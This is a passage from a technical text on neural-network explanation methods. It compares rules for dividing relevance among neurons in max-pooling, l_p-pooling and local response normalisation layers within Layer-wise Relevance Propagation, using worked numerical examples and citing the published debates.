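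A related problem is that the neuron with the second-largest activation receives no relevance, even if its activation is almost as large as the maximum. In a pool with activations 4 and 3.99, the first neuron gets a relevance of 4, but setting it to zero lowers the output by only 0.01, because the pool then outputs 3.99. Shapley values, which average a neuron's effect over all orders in which neurons could join the pool, would give both neurons a share. The rule can therefore also do badly on selectivity, because the score hardly falls if a test removes the neuron with the largest activation first.

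How serious this problem is depends on the network. When one activation is clearly the largest, it stays the largest under small changes, and the second-largest could not replace it. The problem arises when activations are nearly tied, which is likely wherever neighbouring positions respond to the same edge or texture.

### What happens when the image shifts

Shifting an image by one pixel can change which neurons share a pool. Suppose a layer has the activations 0, 3, 4, 0, the pools are the first two and the last two neurons, and the network's score is the sum of the two pooled values. The score is 3 + 4 = 7, and the relevances are 0, 3, 4, 0. After a shift of one position to the right, the activations are 0, 0, 3, 4. Now 3 and 4 share a pool, so the score is 4 and the relevances are 0, 0, 0, 4. The feature with activation 3 is missing from the heatmap, although it is still in the image.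 Part of the change in the heatmap reflects the drop in the score.

Near-ties in higher layers can move relevance much further. Each 2 × 2 pooling layer halves the resolution, so after four of them, neighbouring positions correspond to areas 16 pixels apart in the image. If a one-pixel shift reverses a near-tie in the next pooling layer, a bright spot in the heatmap can jump by about 16 pixels while the score barely changes.

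Montavon and colleagues describe a way to smooth noisy heatmaps by computing them for several slightly shifted copies of the image, shifting them back and averaging them. This also helps here. In the example, averaging over the original and the shifted copy gives 0, 1.5, 4, 0, so the weaker feature is visible again. Each copy requires an extra pass through the network, and the relevances add up to the average score, 5.5, instead of the original 7.

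They advise building new networks with sum-pooling because it fits the theory of deep Taylor decomposition better. The same example adds a practical reason, since with sum-pooling the score is 7 before and after the shift, and the relevances move with the image, from 0, 3, 4, 0 to 0, 0, 3, 4.

The advice has a drawback for networks that rely on the maximum. In the text classifier, summing a filter's responses over 400 words would let many weak matches outweigh a single strong one. The advice also doesn't help with a network already trained with max-pooling, because replacing the layer would change the predictions to be explained.

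## l_p-pooling: relevance in proportion to activation

The proportional rule gives each neuron in a pool a share of the relevance equal to its share of the total activation. If neuron k pools the activations x_j, then

R_{j←k} = x_j / Σ_j′ x_j′ · R_k

where the sum runs over the pool. In the pool (4, 3, 2, 1) with R_k = 4, the activations add up to 10, so each neuron receives 0.4 times its activation: (1.6, 1.2, 0.8, 0.4). The winner-take-all rule would give (4, 0, 0, 0).

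The exponent p does not appear in the formula, so the rule splits this pool in the same proportions whether the layer outputs the sum (10), the l_2 norm (about 5.48) or the maximum (4). Ties need no special treatment. If a post contains "orbit" five times, a filter that responds to single words passes the same relevance to all five. Where pools overlap, each neuron receives the sum of its shares. In the earlier row 1, 4, 2, 3, with relevances of 4 and 2 on the two overlapping pools, the neurons receive 0.57, 3.17, 1.59 and 0.67.

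The rule takes little programming. Montavon (2016), in *Tutorial*, explains a picture of a castle with VGG-16, a convolutional network with five max-pooling layers. The program leaves the prediction alone but replaces each max-pooling layer with average-pooling in the backward pass. For the pool (4, 3, 2, 1) it computes:

1. the average activation, 2.5
2. the relevance divided by this average, 4/2.5 = 1.6
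3. the result times each neuron's weight in the average, 1.6 × 1/4 = 0.4
4. this factor times each activation, which gives 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4

In average-pooling, the last step makes the shares of relevance proportional to activation rather than equal. To avoid dividing by zero, the program adds 10⁻⁹ to the average. In the two pooling layers nearest the output, it also adds a term ε, equal to a quarter of the layer's root mean square, as it does in the convolutions around them. A pool whose average equals the root mean square then passes on 80% of its relevance, and one whose average is a tenth of that passes on 29%. The loss comes from ε, because the proportional rule alone conserves relevance exactly.

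### The derivation for sum-pooling

Montavon and colleagues derived the rule in their 2015 deep Taylor paper, which appeared in a journal in 2017. They start with a small network in which ReLU neurons feed one sum-pooling neuron. Its output is the score to explain, so

R_k = Σ_j x_j

A root point is a set of activations that add up to zero. There are many, such as (1, −1, 0, 0), but a ReLU cannot produce a negative activation, and non-negative numbers add up to zero only if all of them are zero. That leaves the origin as the only admissible root. The sum has slope 1 in every activation, so the Taylor terms are

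R_j = 1 · (x_j − 0) = x_j

The expansion is exact because a sum is linear. If further layers follow and R_k is a constant multiple of the sum, the same constant multiplies every share, which gives the proportional rule.

The ban on negative activations affects how relevance is divided. Without it, one could choose the root closest to (4, 3, 2, 1) in straight-line distance, which is (1.5, 0.5, −0.5, −1.5). Each activation is 2.5 higher than its value at this root, so every neuron would receive the same relevance, 2.5.

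### From the sum to the maximum

To extend the rule to other values of p, Montavon and colleagues assume that the z⁺ rule has already carried the relevance through the layer above. Write y_k for the pooled value and l for the neurons of that upper layer. Then

R_k = Σ_l (y_k w_kl⁺ / Σ_k′ y_k′ w_k′l⁺) · R_l

Every term contains the factor y_k. Taking it out, then multiplying and dividing by the sum of the pool, gives

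R_k = (Σ_j x_j) · c_k · d_k

c_k = ‖x‖_p / ‖x‖_1 = y_k / Σ_j x_j

d_k = Σ_l w_kl⁺ R_l / Σ_k′ y_k′ w_k′l⁺

The pooling ratio c_k is the pooled value divided by the sum of the inputs, and d_k represents the influence of the higher layers. For max-pooling over (4, 3, 2, 1), the pooled value is 4 and the sum is 10, so c_k is 0.4. If the relevance is 4, d_k is 1.

The algebra is exact up to this point, but Montavon and colleagues then treat c_k and d_k as constants, arguing that both depend only weakly on the activations in the pool. This makes R_k a fixed multiple of the sum, so the argument for sum-pooling applies to every p.

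The assumption is often reasonable for d_k. The earlier neuron has inputs 3, 1 and 1, weights 2, 2 and −3, and a relevance of twice its activation. If its first input is a pooled value, the z⁺ rule assigns that input a relevance of 7.5, so d_k is 2.5. If the pooled value rises from 3 to 4, the neuron's activation rises from 5 to 7 and its relevance from 10 to 14. The pooled value then receives 11.2, so d_k is 2.8, an increase of 12% for a rise of a third in the pooled value. With only positive weights and no bias, d_k would not have changed.

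### How constant is the pooling ratio?

The pooling ratio stays the same if the neurons in a pool swap activations or if all activations grow by the same factor, but most other changes alter it. Over n neurons, it ranges from n^(1/p − 1), when all activations are equal, to 1, when only one neuron is active. For max-pooling, the lower limit is 1/n. In a pool of four, the ratio is always 1 at p = 1, lies between 0.5 and 1 at p = 2, and lies between 0.25 and 1 for max-pooling. The assumption that the ratio is constant is therefore exact for sum-pooling and weakest for max-pooling, which already has a competing rule.

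Raising the smallest activation in the example from 1 to 2 shows the problem:

| | Pool (4, 3, 2, 1) | Pool (4, 3, 2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10 | 11 |
| Maximum | 4 | 4 |
| Pooling ratio c_k | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Proportional rule | 1.60, 1.20, 0.80, 0.40 | 1.45, 1.09, 0.73, 0.73 |
| Winner-take-all rule | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 4, 0, 0, 0 |

The maximum is still 4, so nothing above the pool changes and R_k remains 4. If c_k were constant, R_k would have risen to 4.4. Although the change had no effect on the prediction, the proportional rule lowers the winner's relevance by about 0.15 and raises the weakest neuron's by 0.33.

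The assumption gives R_k a slope of 0.4 with respect to each of the four activations. The true slopes are 1 for the largest activation and 0 for the others. Multiplying each slope by its activation and adding the results gives 4 in both cases, so checking conservation cannot distinguish them.

The assumption that c_k is constant holds exactly along the path from the activations to the root point, because scaling all activations in the pool towards zero by the same factor leaves c_k unchanged. The total relevance is therefore correct, but its split between neurons depends on the separate slopes, which are wrong. Expanding the actual maximum along the same path produces the winner-take-all rule.

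For max-pooling, the derivation explains a rescaled sum instead of the maximum. This may still be useful, because a strong activation below the maximum shows that the feature is also present elsewhere in the pool. But the justification for the rule has to come from the heatmaps it produces.

The 2015 paper also proposes a "min-max" relevance model that avoids the two constants. The model is a small trained network that predicts R_k as a sum of ReLU outputs, with the relevance from higher layers entering as a negative bias. The sum-pooling argument is exact for this model, but it requires extra training and conserves relevance only to the extent that its predictions match the true relevance.

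Montavon and colleagues compared the two approaches on a network that detected a digit from 0 to 3 beside a distracting digit from 4 to 9. The network had two layers of 400 ReLU neurons. The first fed 100 sum-pooling neurons, four to a pool, and the second fed a single output. The heatmaps were of similar quality. The version with constants conserved relevance fully, and the trained version nearly did. But with sum-pooling the ratio c_k is always 1, so this experiment could not show any harm from treating it as constant.

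They also applied the version with constants to CaffeNet and GoogleNet, which do use max-pooling. The heatmaps covered whole objects and looked similar for both networks. In the paper's supplement, heatmaps from the αβ- and ε-rules were sharper and put less relevance on irrelevant parts of the image. These comparisons changed the rules for weighted sums, so they do not isolate the effect of the pooling rule.

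### The objection to deep Taylor decomposition

The derivation uses deep Taylor decomposition, which has also drawn more general criticism. Sixt and Landgraf proved that the method reduces to gradient × input if the root points stay fixed, and that it can justify any explanation if the root points may change with the input.

In sum-pooling, the root is fixed at zero. Gradient × input gives each neuron its activation times a slope of 1, as the proportional rule does, so the proof is not a problem here. In max-pooling, the two methods differ only because the derivation replaces the maximum with a sum.

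Moving roots cause trouble because the relevance found in one layer becomes the function expanded in the next layer down, so its slope matters as well as its value. Suppose a neuron has activation a = 2 and relevance equal to a. (Sixt and Landgraf call any expansion point a root point, even if the function is not zero there.) With a root fixed at 1, the Taylor term is a − 1, which has slope 1, while with a root at a/2, the term is a/2, which has slope 1/2. Both terms equal 1 at a = 2, but the slopes used in the next expansion differ by a factor of two. By choosing how the root moves, one can produce any slope and hence any heatmap further down.

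Sixt and Landgraf also argue that the factor linking a neuron's relevance to its activation cannot be constant across all inputs, because a different input can produce a completely different output. It can be constant locally, provided that the root point lies in the same linear region as the input. They tested four rules for weighted sums on a small network with random weights, and every rule gave some root points outside that region. Some root points did not even change the network's output.

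The proportional rule can be defended against the claim that anything can be justified, because that claim assumes a free choice of root points, whereas Montavon and colleagues require roots that the layer's inputs could take. Only one point meets this requirement for sum-pooling. The defence is weaker for weighted sums, where many points meet it. The experiment was meant to refute a general guarantee, and an untrained network is enough for that, but it does not measure how misleading the heatmaps of trained networks are. Sixt and Landgraf expect deeper networks to do worse, because they have many more linear regions.

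Even if its derivation fails, the proportional rule still conserves relevance and behaves the same way near ties, because both properties follow from the formula alone.

Another of Sixt and Landgraf's results is harder to answer, because the derivation relies on the z⁺ rule in the layer above. They trained a network that answered questions about pictures of simple objects with 93.47% accuracy, and compared 1,000 heatmaps from the z⁺ rule. The heatmaps hardly changed when computed for a wrong answer instead of the right one. Applying the basic rule in the fully connected layers near the output makes heatmaps respond to the chosen class. But d_k can then be negative, or very large where contributions nearly cancel, which makes it difficult to defend treating d_k as a constant.

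### The gain in continuity

The strongest argument for the proportional rule is its behaviour when two activations are nearly equal. Take f = max(x_1, x_2) and the inputs (1 + δ, 1) and (1, 1 + δ) again. At the first input the relevances are

R_1 = (1 + δ)² / (2 + δ) and R_2 = (1 + δ) / (2 + δ)

and at the second they change places. Each relevance changes by δ(1 + δ)/(2 + δ), while the input moves by √2 · δ. The continuity quotient is

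2δ(1 + δ) / ((2 + δ) · √2 · δ) = √2(1 + δ) / (2 + δ)

which tends to √2/2, or about 0.71, as δ shrinks.

| δ | Winner-take-all rule | Proportional rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15.6 | 0.741 |
| 0.01 | 143 | 0.711 |
| 0.001 | 1,416 | 0.707 |

The proportional rule is most sensitive when one neuron is active and the rest are close to zero, rather than at near-ties, because any new activation takes relevance from the winner. For a pool of n non-negative activations whose relevance equals the maximum activation, the largest possible quotient is √(4n − 3), whereas the quotient is unbounded under winner-take-all. This maximum is about 2.2 for two neurons and 3.6 for a 2 × 2 pool.

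The rule also helps when an image shifts. In the earlier example, where a shift put the activations 3 and 4 into the same pool, the rule divides the pool's relevance of 4 into 1.71 and 2.29, so the weaker feature stays visible.

In the preprint of their 2017 tutorial, Montavon and colleagues write that the rule "ensures explanation continuity". This is true of the pooling step but not of the whole heatmap. If the basic rule in a higher layer makes R_k jump, the proportional rule passes the jump to every neuron in the pool. The limit above also depends on R_k shrinking with the pooled value. If R_k stayed at 1 while the pool changed from (0.001, 0) to (0, 0.001), the relevances would move from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and the quotient would be about 1,414.

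The tutorial's illustration with max(x_1, x_2) applies the z⁺ rule to the ReLU network described earlier, so it does not test the pooling rule either. When x_1 is the larger input, the z⁺ rule assigns x_1 − x_2/2 to x_1 and x_2/2 to x_2. At the input (4, 1) these shares are 3.5 and 0.5, whereas a max-pooling layer with the proportional rule gives 3.2 and 0.8. Both explanations are continuous, but they differ for the same function, so the combination of rules is not implementation-invariant.

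### Wider heatmaps

Under the proportional rule, the winning input in each pool of a max-pooling layer receives a fraction c_k of the pool's relevance. In the pool (4, 3, 2, 1), that fraction is 40%. Along a chain of winning inputs through three such layers, only 6.4% of the relevance at the top reaches the bottom, and the rest goes to neighbouring positions.

Large pools make this much worse. In the text classifier described earlier, a filter can have 399 positions. Suppose its best match has an activation of 5 and the other 398 positions average 0.1. The activations add up to 44.8, so the best match receives only 11% of the relevance.

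Spreading relevance can nevertheless improve selectivity when a pool contains several equally strong activations. For example, suppose the score is the sum of the maxima of two pools, (4, 0) and (5, 5), which is 4 + 5 = 9. If the first position wins ties, winner-take-all assigns relevance (4, 0) and (5, 0). A pixel-flipping test would remove one of the fives first, and the score would stay at 9 because the second pool's maximum is still 5. The proportional rule assigns (4, 0) and (2.5, 2.5), so the test removes the four first and the score drops to 5.

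### Negative activations

The proportional rule is safe only if the activations in a pool cannot be negative. After a ReLU, the denominator is zero only when the whole pool is inactive, and under the z⁺ rule such a pool has no relevance to divide.

Some networks apply pooling before the ReLU, or use activation functions with negative outputs. In the pool (4, −3, −2, 1) the activations add up to zero, and the rule is undefined although the maximum is an ordinary 4. Small changes to the last activation have enormous effects:

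| Pool | Sum | Relevances for R_k = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| (4, −3, −2, 1.1) | 0.1 | 160, −120, −80, 44 |
| (4, −3, −2, 0.9) | −0.1 | −160, 120, 80, −36 |

Relevance is conserved in both rows, but every sign flips between them. The proportional rule is far less continuous here than winner-take-all, which would give all 4 units to the first neuron in both rows. The derivation also fails, because zero is no longer the only admissible root.

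Adding an ε to the denominator would limit these values but leak relevance, as in the ε-rule. When a ReLU directly follows the max-pooling layer, a cleaner solution is to swap the two layers. This doesn't change any prediction, because taking the maximum and then applying the ReLU gives the same result as the opposite order. The pool (4, −3, −2, 1.1) becomes (4, 0, 0, 1.1), and the proportional rule assigns 3.14 to the first neuron and 0.86 to the last.

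## Other ways to divide relevance within a pool

Winner-take-all and the proportional rule are the best-known ways to divide relevance within a pool, but there are at least four others. Three favour the largest activation without giving it all the relevance, and one does not use the activations.

### Power shares

Gradient × input supplies a rule for l_p-pooling directly. For y = (Σ_j x_j^p)^(1/p), the derivative is

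∂y/∂x_j = x_j^(p−1) · (Σ_j′ x_j′^p)^(1/p − 1)

Multiplying it by x_j/y, as in the layer-by-layer form of gradient × input, gives

R_{j←k} = x_j^p / Σ_j′ x_j′^p · R_k

The shares add up to 1, so the rule conserves relevance. It equals the proportional rule at p = 1 and approaches winner-take-all as p grows. In the pool (4, 3, 2, 1) with R_k = 4, p = 2 gives relevances of 2.13, 1.20, 0.53 and 0.13. At p = 10, the first neuron receives 3.78, the second 0.21, and the other two almost nothing.

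The exponent in the rule need not match the layer, so one could apply power shares with a moderate p to a max-pooling layer as a compromise between sharpness and continuity. For f = max(x_1, x_2), when two nearly tied inputs change places, the continuity quotient tends to p/√2, which is 0.7 for the proportional rule (p = 1), 1.4 at p = 2 and 7.1 at p = 10.

Bach and colleagues also used power shares, and justified winner-take-all as a limit of them. For bag-of-words models, they first give the proportional formula for sum-pooling. They then replace it with power shares because it ignores how the model pools, which could make it "inappropriate weighting for max-pooling or general p-means pooling". (A p-mean is the l_p norm divided by a constant, which cancels out of the shares.) The deep Taylor paper of the same year, which also has Montavon as an author, instead recommends the proportional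 formula for every p.

An even exponent also keeps the denominator positive when activations are negative. The proportional rule fails on the pool (4, −3, −2, 1) because the activations sum to zero, but their squares sum to 30. However, the neuron at −3 then receives 1.20 and the neuron at 1 only 0.13, which makes little sense if the layer outputs the maximum.

### Equal shares

The simplest alternative gives each of the n neurons in a pool an equal share of the relevance, R_k/n. Koenen and Wright's R package innsight uses winner-take-all by default, but users can change this if it leaves too many zeros in the backward pass. According to the documentation, the package then treats max-pooling as average-pooling and distributes the relevance equally over the pool.

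Under LRP's basic rule, those two descriptions disagree, because average-pooling leads to the proportional rule. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) reaches the same result with a Taylor expansion at zero. Running a program on the pool (4, 3, 2, 1) with R_k = 4 would show which rule it applies, since only equal shares give each neuron 1.

Giving every neuron in the pool an equal share is as continuous as conservation allows, because the shares change only when R_k does. But inactive neurons then receive relevance. In the pool (4, 0, 0, 0) with R_k = 4, each neuron gets 1, although three of them contributed nothing. This causes another problem one layer down. Suppose one of the inactive ReLU neurons has inputs that contribute 3 and −5, a total of −2. The basic rule divides its relevance of 1 into −1.5 and 2.5, so the input that made the neuron inactive counts as evidence for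 the class.

### Shapley shares

Shapley values, the averages over orders of joining mentioned earlier, come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. In a pool, neurons that have not yet joined count as zero, and each arrival counts by how much it raises the maximum. For two neurons with x_1 ≥ x_2 there are only two orders. If the first neuron arrives first, it adds x_1 and the second adds nothing. If it arrives second, it adds x_1 − x_2. The averages are

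φ_1 = x_1 − x_2/2 and φ_2 = x_2/2

For a larger pool, sort the activations so that x_1 ≥ x_2 ≥ … ≥ x_n ≥ 0 and set x_{n+1} = 0. Then

φ_j = Σ_{i=j}^{n} (x_i − x_{i+1}) / i

These shares add up to the maximum, x_1. If the pool's relevance is some other number, one multiplies them all by R_k/x_1.

The formula cuts the output into slices and divides each slice equally among the neurons whose activations reach it. For activations (4, 3, 2, 1), all four neurons share the first unit, three share the second, two share the third, and the largest receives all of the fourth. The largest neuron therefore receives 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1 ≈ 2.08, and the others receive 1.08, 0.58 and 0.25.

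Computing exact Shapley values usually requires the function's output for all 2^n subsets of its n inputs, as *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm* (2019) notes, but the max function is an exception. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) reduced the time for this function from the order of n · 2^n to n² by sorting the inputs. *DeepCSHAP* (2024), which extends the approach to networks that compute with complex numbers, multiplies the sorted activations by weights that depend only on the size of the pool and so can be computed in advance.

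Lundberg and Lee also argue for Shapley values on theoretical grounds, showing that no other method satisfies three conditions at once. The shares must add up to the output, an absent input must receive nothing, and an input's share must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every combination of inputs.

Proportional and power shares fail only the last condition. Take the pools (4, 3) and (10, 3), with R_k equal to the maximum. In both, the second neuron raises the maximum by 3 if it is added first and by nothing if it is added second, so its share should be the same. The Shapley share is 1.5 in both pools, but the proportional share rises from 1.71 to 2.31, and the power share for p = 2 falls from 1.44 to 0.83.

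Shapley shares are also more continuous than proportional ones in the worst case. For a pool of four whose relevance equals its maximum, the largest possible continuity quotient is about 1.5 for Shapley shares and 3.6 for proportional ones.

All of this depends on giving absent neurons the value zero. If they counted as 2 instead, the neurons in the pool (4, 3, 2, 1) would share only the rise from 2 to 4, receiving 1.5, 0.5, 0 and 0.

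Lundberg and Lee also tested how people assign credit for a maximum. They told 52 participants about three men who scored 5, 4 and 0 and together earned $5, because the group was paid according to its best score. The participants' division of the credit agreed much better with Shapley values, which are $3, $2 and $0, than with the explanation methods DeepLIFT and LIME. But the proportional rule gives $2.78, $2.22 and $0, which rounds to the same whole dollars, so the study hardly distinguishes Shapley from proportional shares. It is evidence against winner-take-all as a model of how people assign credit, but people's sense of fairness may not apply to neurons.

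For neural networks, Lundberg and Lee propose Deep SHAP, which computes Shapley values one component at a time. It divides each input's Shapley value by the difference between the input and a reference, usually the input's average over a dataset. It then multiplies these factors from layer to layer, as the chain rule multiplies derivatives. With a reference of zero, the factors for the pool (4, 3, 2, 1) are 0.52, 0.36, 0.29 and 0.25. The final values only approximate the Shapley values of the whole network, because this procedure treats the network as linear.

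### The maximum as a ReLU network

Shapley shares also appear, without the name, in the 2017 tutorial by Montavon and colleagues. They come from the ReLU network for max(x_1, x_2) described earlier, with its hidden neurons for x_1 − x_2, x_2 − x_1 and x_1 + x_2. For the input (4, 3), the z⁺ rule works as follows:

1. The hidden activations are 1, 0 and 7, so the output is 0.5 + 0 + 3.5 = 4.
2. The output neuron passes relevances of 0.5, 0 and 3.5 to the hidden neurons.
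3. The first hidden neuron has a positive weight only for x_1, so x_1 receives its whole 0.5.
4. The third has equal weights for both inputs and divides its 3.5 in the ratio 4 to 3, which gives 2 to x_1 and 1.5 to x_2.
5. The totals are 2.5 for x_1 and 1.5 for x_2.

These are exactly the Shapley shares, and the two rules agree for every pair of non-negative inputs. The proportional rule would give 2.29 and 1.71. The tutorial's continuity figure therefore illustrates the Shapley rule.

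The match holds only for two inputs. Three copies of the network can compute the maximum of four numbers, with two copies each taking the maximum of a pair and the third taking the maximum of the results. For activations 4, 3, 2 and 1, the z⁺ rule gives relevances of 1.88, 1.13, 0.75 and 0.25 if the pairs are (4, 3) and (2, 1), and 2.19, 1.00, 0.50 and 0.31 if they are (4, 1) and (3, 2). Neither result equals the Shapley shares, and the two results differ even though the choice of pairs has no effect on the prediction.

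### Softened maximum and minimum

Some models use a smooth version of the maximum,

y = (1/β) · log Σ_j exp(β x_j)

where a larger β brings y closer to the true maximum. For the pool (4, 3, 2, 1) it is 4.44 at β = 1. *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks* derives the rule

R_{j←k} = exp(β x_j) / Σ_j′ exp(β x_j′) · R_k

and a matching rule for a soft minimum, with −β in place of β.

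The rule is derived with a Taylor expansion around an unusual root point. Shifting all activations by the same amount changes the output by that amount, so the function is linear along this direction, and the root point lies on that line. Every activation is therefore equally far from its value at the root point, and only the slopes differ between neurons. These slopes are the exponential shares in the rule.

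These shares depend on the differences between activations, whereas power shares depend on their ratios. At β = 1, the largest activation receives 64% of the relevance in (4, 3, 2, 1) but only 29% in (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1), so β has to suit the scale of the layer's activations. Negative activations cause no trouble. The proportional rule flips every sign between (4, −3, −2, 1.1) and (4, −3, −2, 0.9), but with these shares the first neuron receives 3.78 out of 4 in the first pool and 3.82 in the second.

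The paper uses the soft minimum to explain clustering. The k-means algorithm assigns each data point to the cluster with the nearest centre. To measure the evidence for that choice, the paper subtracts the chosen cluster's squared distance from each rival's and computes a soft minimum over the differences. The closest rival matters most because it could most easily have won. For differences of 1, 2 and 5 and β = 1, the rule gives the rivals 72%, 27% and 1% of the relevance. The proportional rule would give the largest share to the most distant rival, even though that rival affects the minimum least.

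A version of k-means for clusters with more complicated shapes also measures how much of an outlier a point is for each cluster, using a soft minimum over the point's distances to the cluster's members. Rewritten as a neural network, this model has a soft maximum layer over the members of the point's own cluster, and soft minimum layers over the members of each rival cluster and over the rival clusters themselves.

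Sharing relevance among rival clusters, instead of passing it all through one as winner-take-all does, makes the explanations more detailed. For an MNIST image of a 0, the relevance passing through the rival cluster "1" formed a vertical bar, and the relevance passing through "3" highlighted a stroke at the top.

The derivation can continue into lower layers only if each neuron's relevance is a nearly linear function of its activation. The paper proves that this linear approximation improves as β grows, but a larger β also makes the rule less continuous and closer to winner-take-all.

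### The rules on one pool

The table shows each rule applied to the pool (4, 3, 2, 1) of a max-pooling layer with R_k = 4. The last column gives the sum of the pool's five outputs in a pixel-flipping test that sets removed activations to zero. Neurons with equal relevance are removed in random order, in which case the column gives the average sum. A lower sum is better.

| Rule | Activation 4 | Activation 3 | Activation 2 | Activation 1 | Sum of outputs |
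|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11.67 |
| Power, p = 10 | 3.78 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10 |
| Softened, β = 1 | 2.58 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 10 |
| Power, p = 2 | 2.13 | 1.20 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 10 |
| Shapley | 2.08 | 1.08 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 10 |
| Proportional | 1.60 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 10 |
| Equal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 13.58 |

(The two values of 0.00 are small but positive, so the rule still ranks all four neurons.)

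Every rule that ranks all four neurons scores 10, because the outputs are 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. Winner-take-all finds the first neuron but leaves the other three tied. Equal shares give no ranking. Bach and colleagues suggest an optional condition that a larger contribution never receives less relevance than a smaller one, but all seven rows satisfy it.

In a network, neurons from different pools are ranked together, so comparing the rules on a single pool is not enough. Suppose the score is the sum of the maxima of (4, 3) and (3, 0). Winner-take-all assigns 4 to the largest activation and removes it first, which lowers the score only from 7 to 6. The proportional rule, Shapley shares and power shares with p = 2 all give that neuron less than 3, so they first remove the 3 from the other pool, and the score falls to 4. Power shares with p = 10 remove the same neuron first as winner-take-all, although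 they tie with the other graded rules in the table.

For the pools (10, 9, 9) and (3, 0, 0), which rule looks better depends on how much of the curve one measures. After two removals, the score is 9 under winner-take-all and 12 under the proportional rule, because both of the proportional rule's removals are from the first pool. After three removals, the score is 9 under winner-take-all and 3 under the proportional rule.

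### Software defaults

Software usually defaults to winner-take-all, sometimes even when the theory behind a method implies a different rule. A public fork of SHAP's *deep_tf.py*, the TensorFlow code for Deep SHAP, assigns the whole change in a pool's output to the position of the maximum. With a reference of zero, this is winner-take-all rather than the Shapley shares that Lundberg and Lee describe.

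Captum, a library of explanation methods for PyTorch, does the same for max-pooling layers in its DeepLIFT code. But for PyTorch's function that takes the larger of two values, the code averages over both orders in which the two values can arrive. With references of zero, the values 4 and 3 receive 2.5 and 1.5 when passed to this function, but 4 and 0 when passed through a max-pooling layer.

### Comparisons on trained networks

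No published study appears to compare these rules on a trained network while keeping the rest of LRP fixed. Lundberg and Lee report that a version of DeepLIFT closer to Shapley values did better than the original on MNIST, but the network they describe has two convolutional and two fully connected layers, and they mention no pooling.

The closest thing to a direct comparison is for a gradient method, RectGrad, which Kim, Seo and colleagues introduced in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019). RectGrad passes gradients back only through neurons whose activation times gradient exceeds a threshold. This threshold makes the heatmaps rough, so the researchers offer the option of smoothing them by dividing the gradient at each max-pooling layer in proportion to the activations.

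They tested it on a small network with two max-pooling layers, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They covered the top-left corner of every training image with the same patch of random pixels. Because the patch contained no information about the class, a good heatmap should leave that corner empty. RectGrad with proportional pooling put the least relevance there, and DeepLIFT and RectGrad without proportional pooling came close. The other methods highlighted the patch noticeably more. A separate test retrained the network after removing pixels, but its results list RectGrad only once, so they don't show the effect of the pooling option.

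RectGrad divides gradients instead of relevances, so even the first test is not quite a test of the proportional rule. In the pool (4, 3, 2, 1), a gradient of 1 becomes 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. RectGrad scores neurons by multiplying these gradients by the activations, which gives 1.6, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. These scores are in the same proportions as power shares with p = 2. They add up to 3 instead of 4, so the step also loses a quarter of the relevance.

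## Local response normalisation: ignored or expanded

The formula that Binder and colleagues use for local response normalisation is

y_k = x_k / (1 + b Σ_i x_i²)^c

The sum runs over neuron k and its neighbours, and b and c are positive constants. A neighbour with a large activation increases the denominator, which moves y_k towards zero but never changes its sign. LRP can pass all of the relevance at y_k to x_k, or it can also give the neighbours negative relevance for suppressing y_k.

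AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet image-recognition competition in 2012, applied this layer after each of its first two convolutional layers. The neighbours are the responses of other filters at the same position in the image, so a filter that responds strongly to an edge dampens a few other filters at that position. CaffeNet, a close copy of AlexNet, and GoogleNet kept the layer. VGG-16 omitted it in 2014, and batch normalisation largely replaced it from 2015 onwards. The choice of rule therefore matters mainly for networks from 2012 to 2015, the ones on which researchers developed and first tested LRP.

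### The identity rule

The identity rule ignores the layer. Each output neuron passes its relevance to the input neuron with the same index:

R_{k←k} = R_k, and R_{j←k} = 0 for every neighbour j

If two outputs have relevances of 4 and 2, the corresponding inputs also receive 4 and 2. The rule conserves relevance exactly, neuron by neuron, and has no denominator that could approach zero.

One can also derive it from the basic rule by detaching the denominator, which means treating it as a constant during the backward pass. (Researchers later applied the same idea to transformers.) Call the whole denominator D. Then y_k = x_k/D is a weighted sum with a single input and a weight of 1/D, and the basic rule gives that input

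(x_k/D) / y_k · R_k = R_k

Without detaching, gradient × input does not conserve relevance in this layer, as the earlier example with b = c = 1 showed.

Binder and colleagues treat the identity rule as the original form of LRP, although Bach and colleagues suggest only a Taylor approximation for local response normalisation. The identity rule probably began as a convenience. Samek and colleagues tested LRP on the Caffe reference network in 2015 and list rules for pooling, ReLU and convolutional layers but none for normalisation, which suggests that they passed relevance through unchanged. Montavon and colleagues bypass normalisation layers in their deep Taylor paper of the same year but give no reason.

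Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, reached the same rule with a method that treats relevance as a probability. Starting from the output, the method repeatedly picks at random one of the neurons that feed the current neuron, and a neuron's relevance is its chance of being picked. For weighted sums, this gives the z⁺ rule, because inputs with negative weights are never picked. For local response normalisation, they write each output as its input times a positive scaling factor and ignore the factor, so each output has only one neuron below it to pick. The method could not give negative relevance to a suppressing neighbour anyway, because a probability cannot be negative.

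The drawback of the identity rule is that the heatmap does not show suppression by neighbours. For example, with x_1 = 2, one neighbour x_2 = 1, b = 0.1 and c = 1, y_1 is 1.33, but it would be 1.43 if x_2 were 0. The neighbour lowers the output by 7% but receives none of the output's relevance.

How much it matters that suppression is ignored depends on the rule used for the weighted sums. The z⁺ rule assigns no relevance to inputs with negative weights, so ignoring suppression by normalisation is at least consistent with it. The basic rule, the ε-rule and the αβ-rule with β = 1 all assign negative relevance to inputs that inhibit a positively relevant neuron. Heatmaps made with these rules already show inhibition through weights, so there is no obvious reason to leave out inhibition through normalisation.

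### Choosing the point of expansion

Binder and colleagues wanted a method for any differentiable neuron that does not fit the weighted-sum form. Their general recipe takes a neuron with output g(x_1, …, x_n), chooses a reference point x̃, and gives input i the contribution

z_i = g(x̃)/n + (∂g/∂x_i at x̃) · (x_i − x̃_i)

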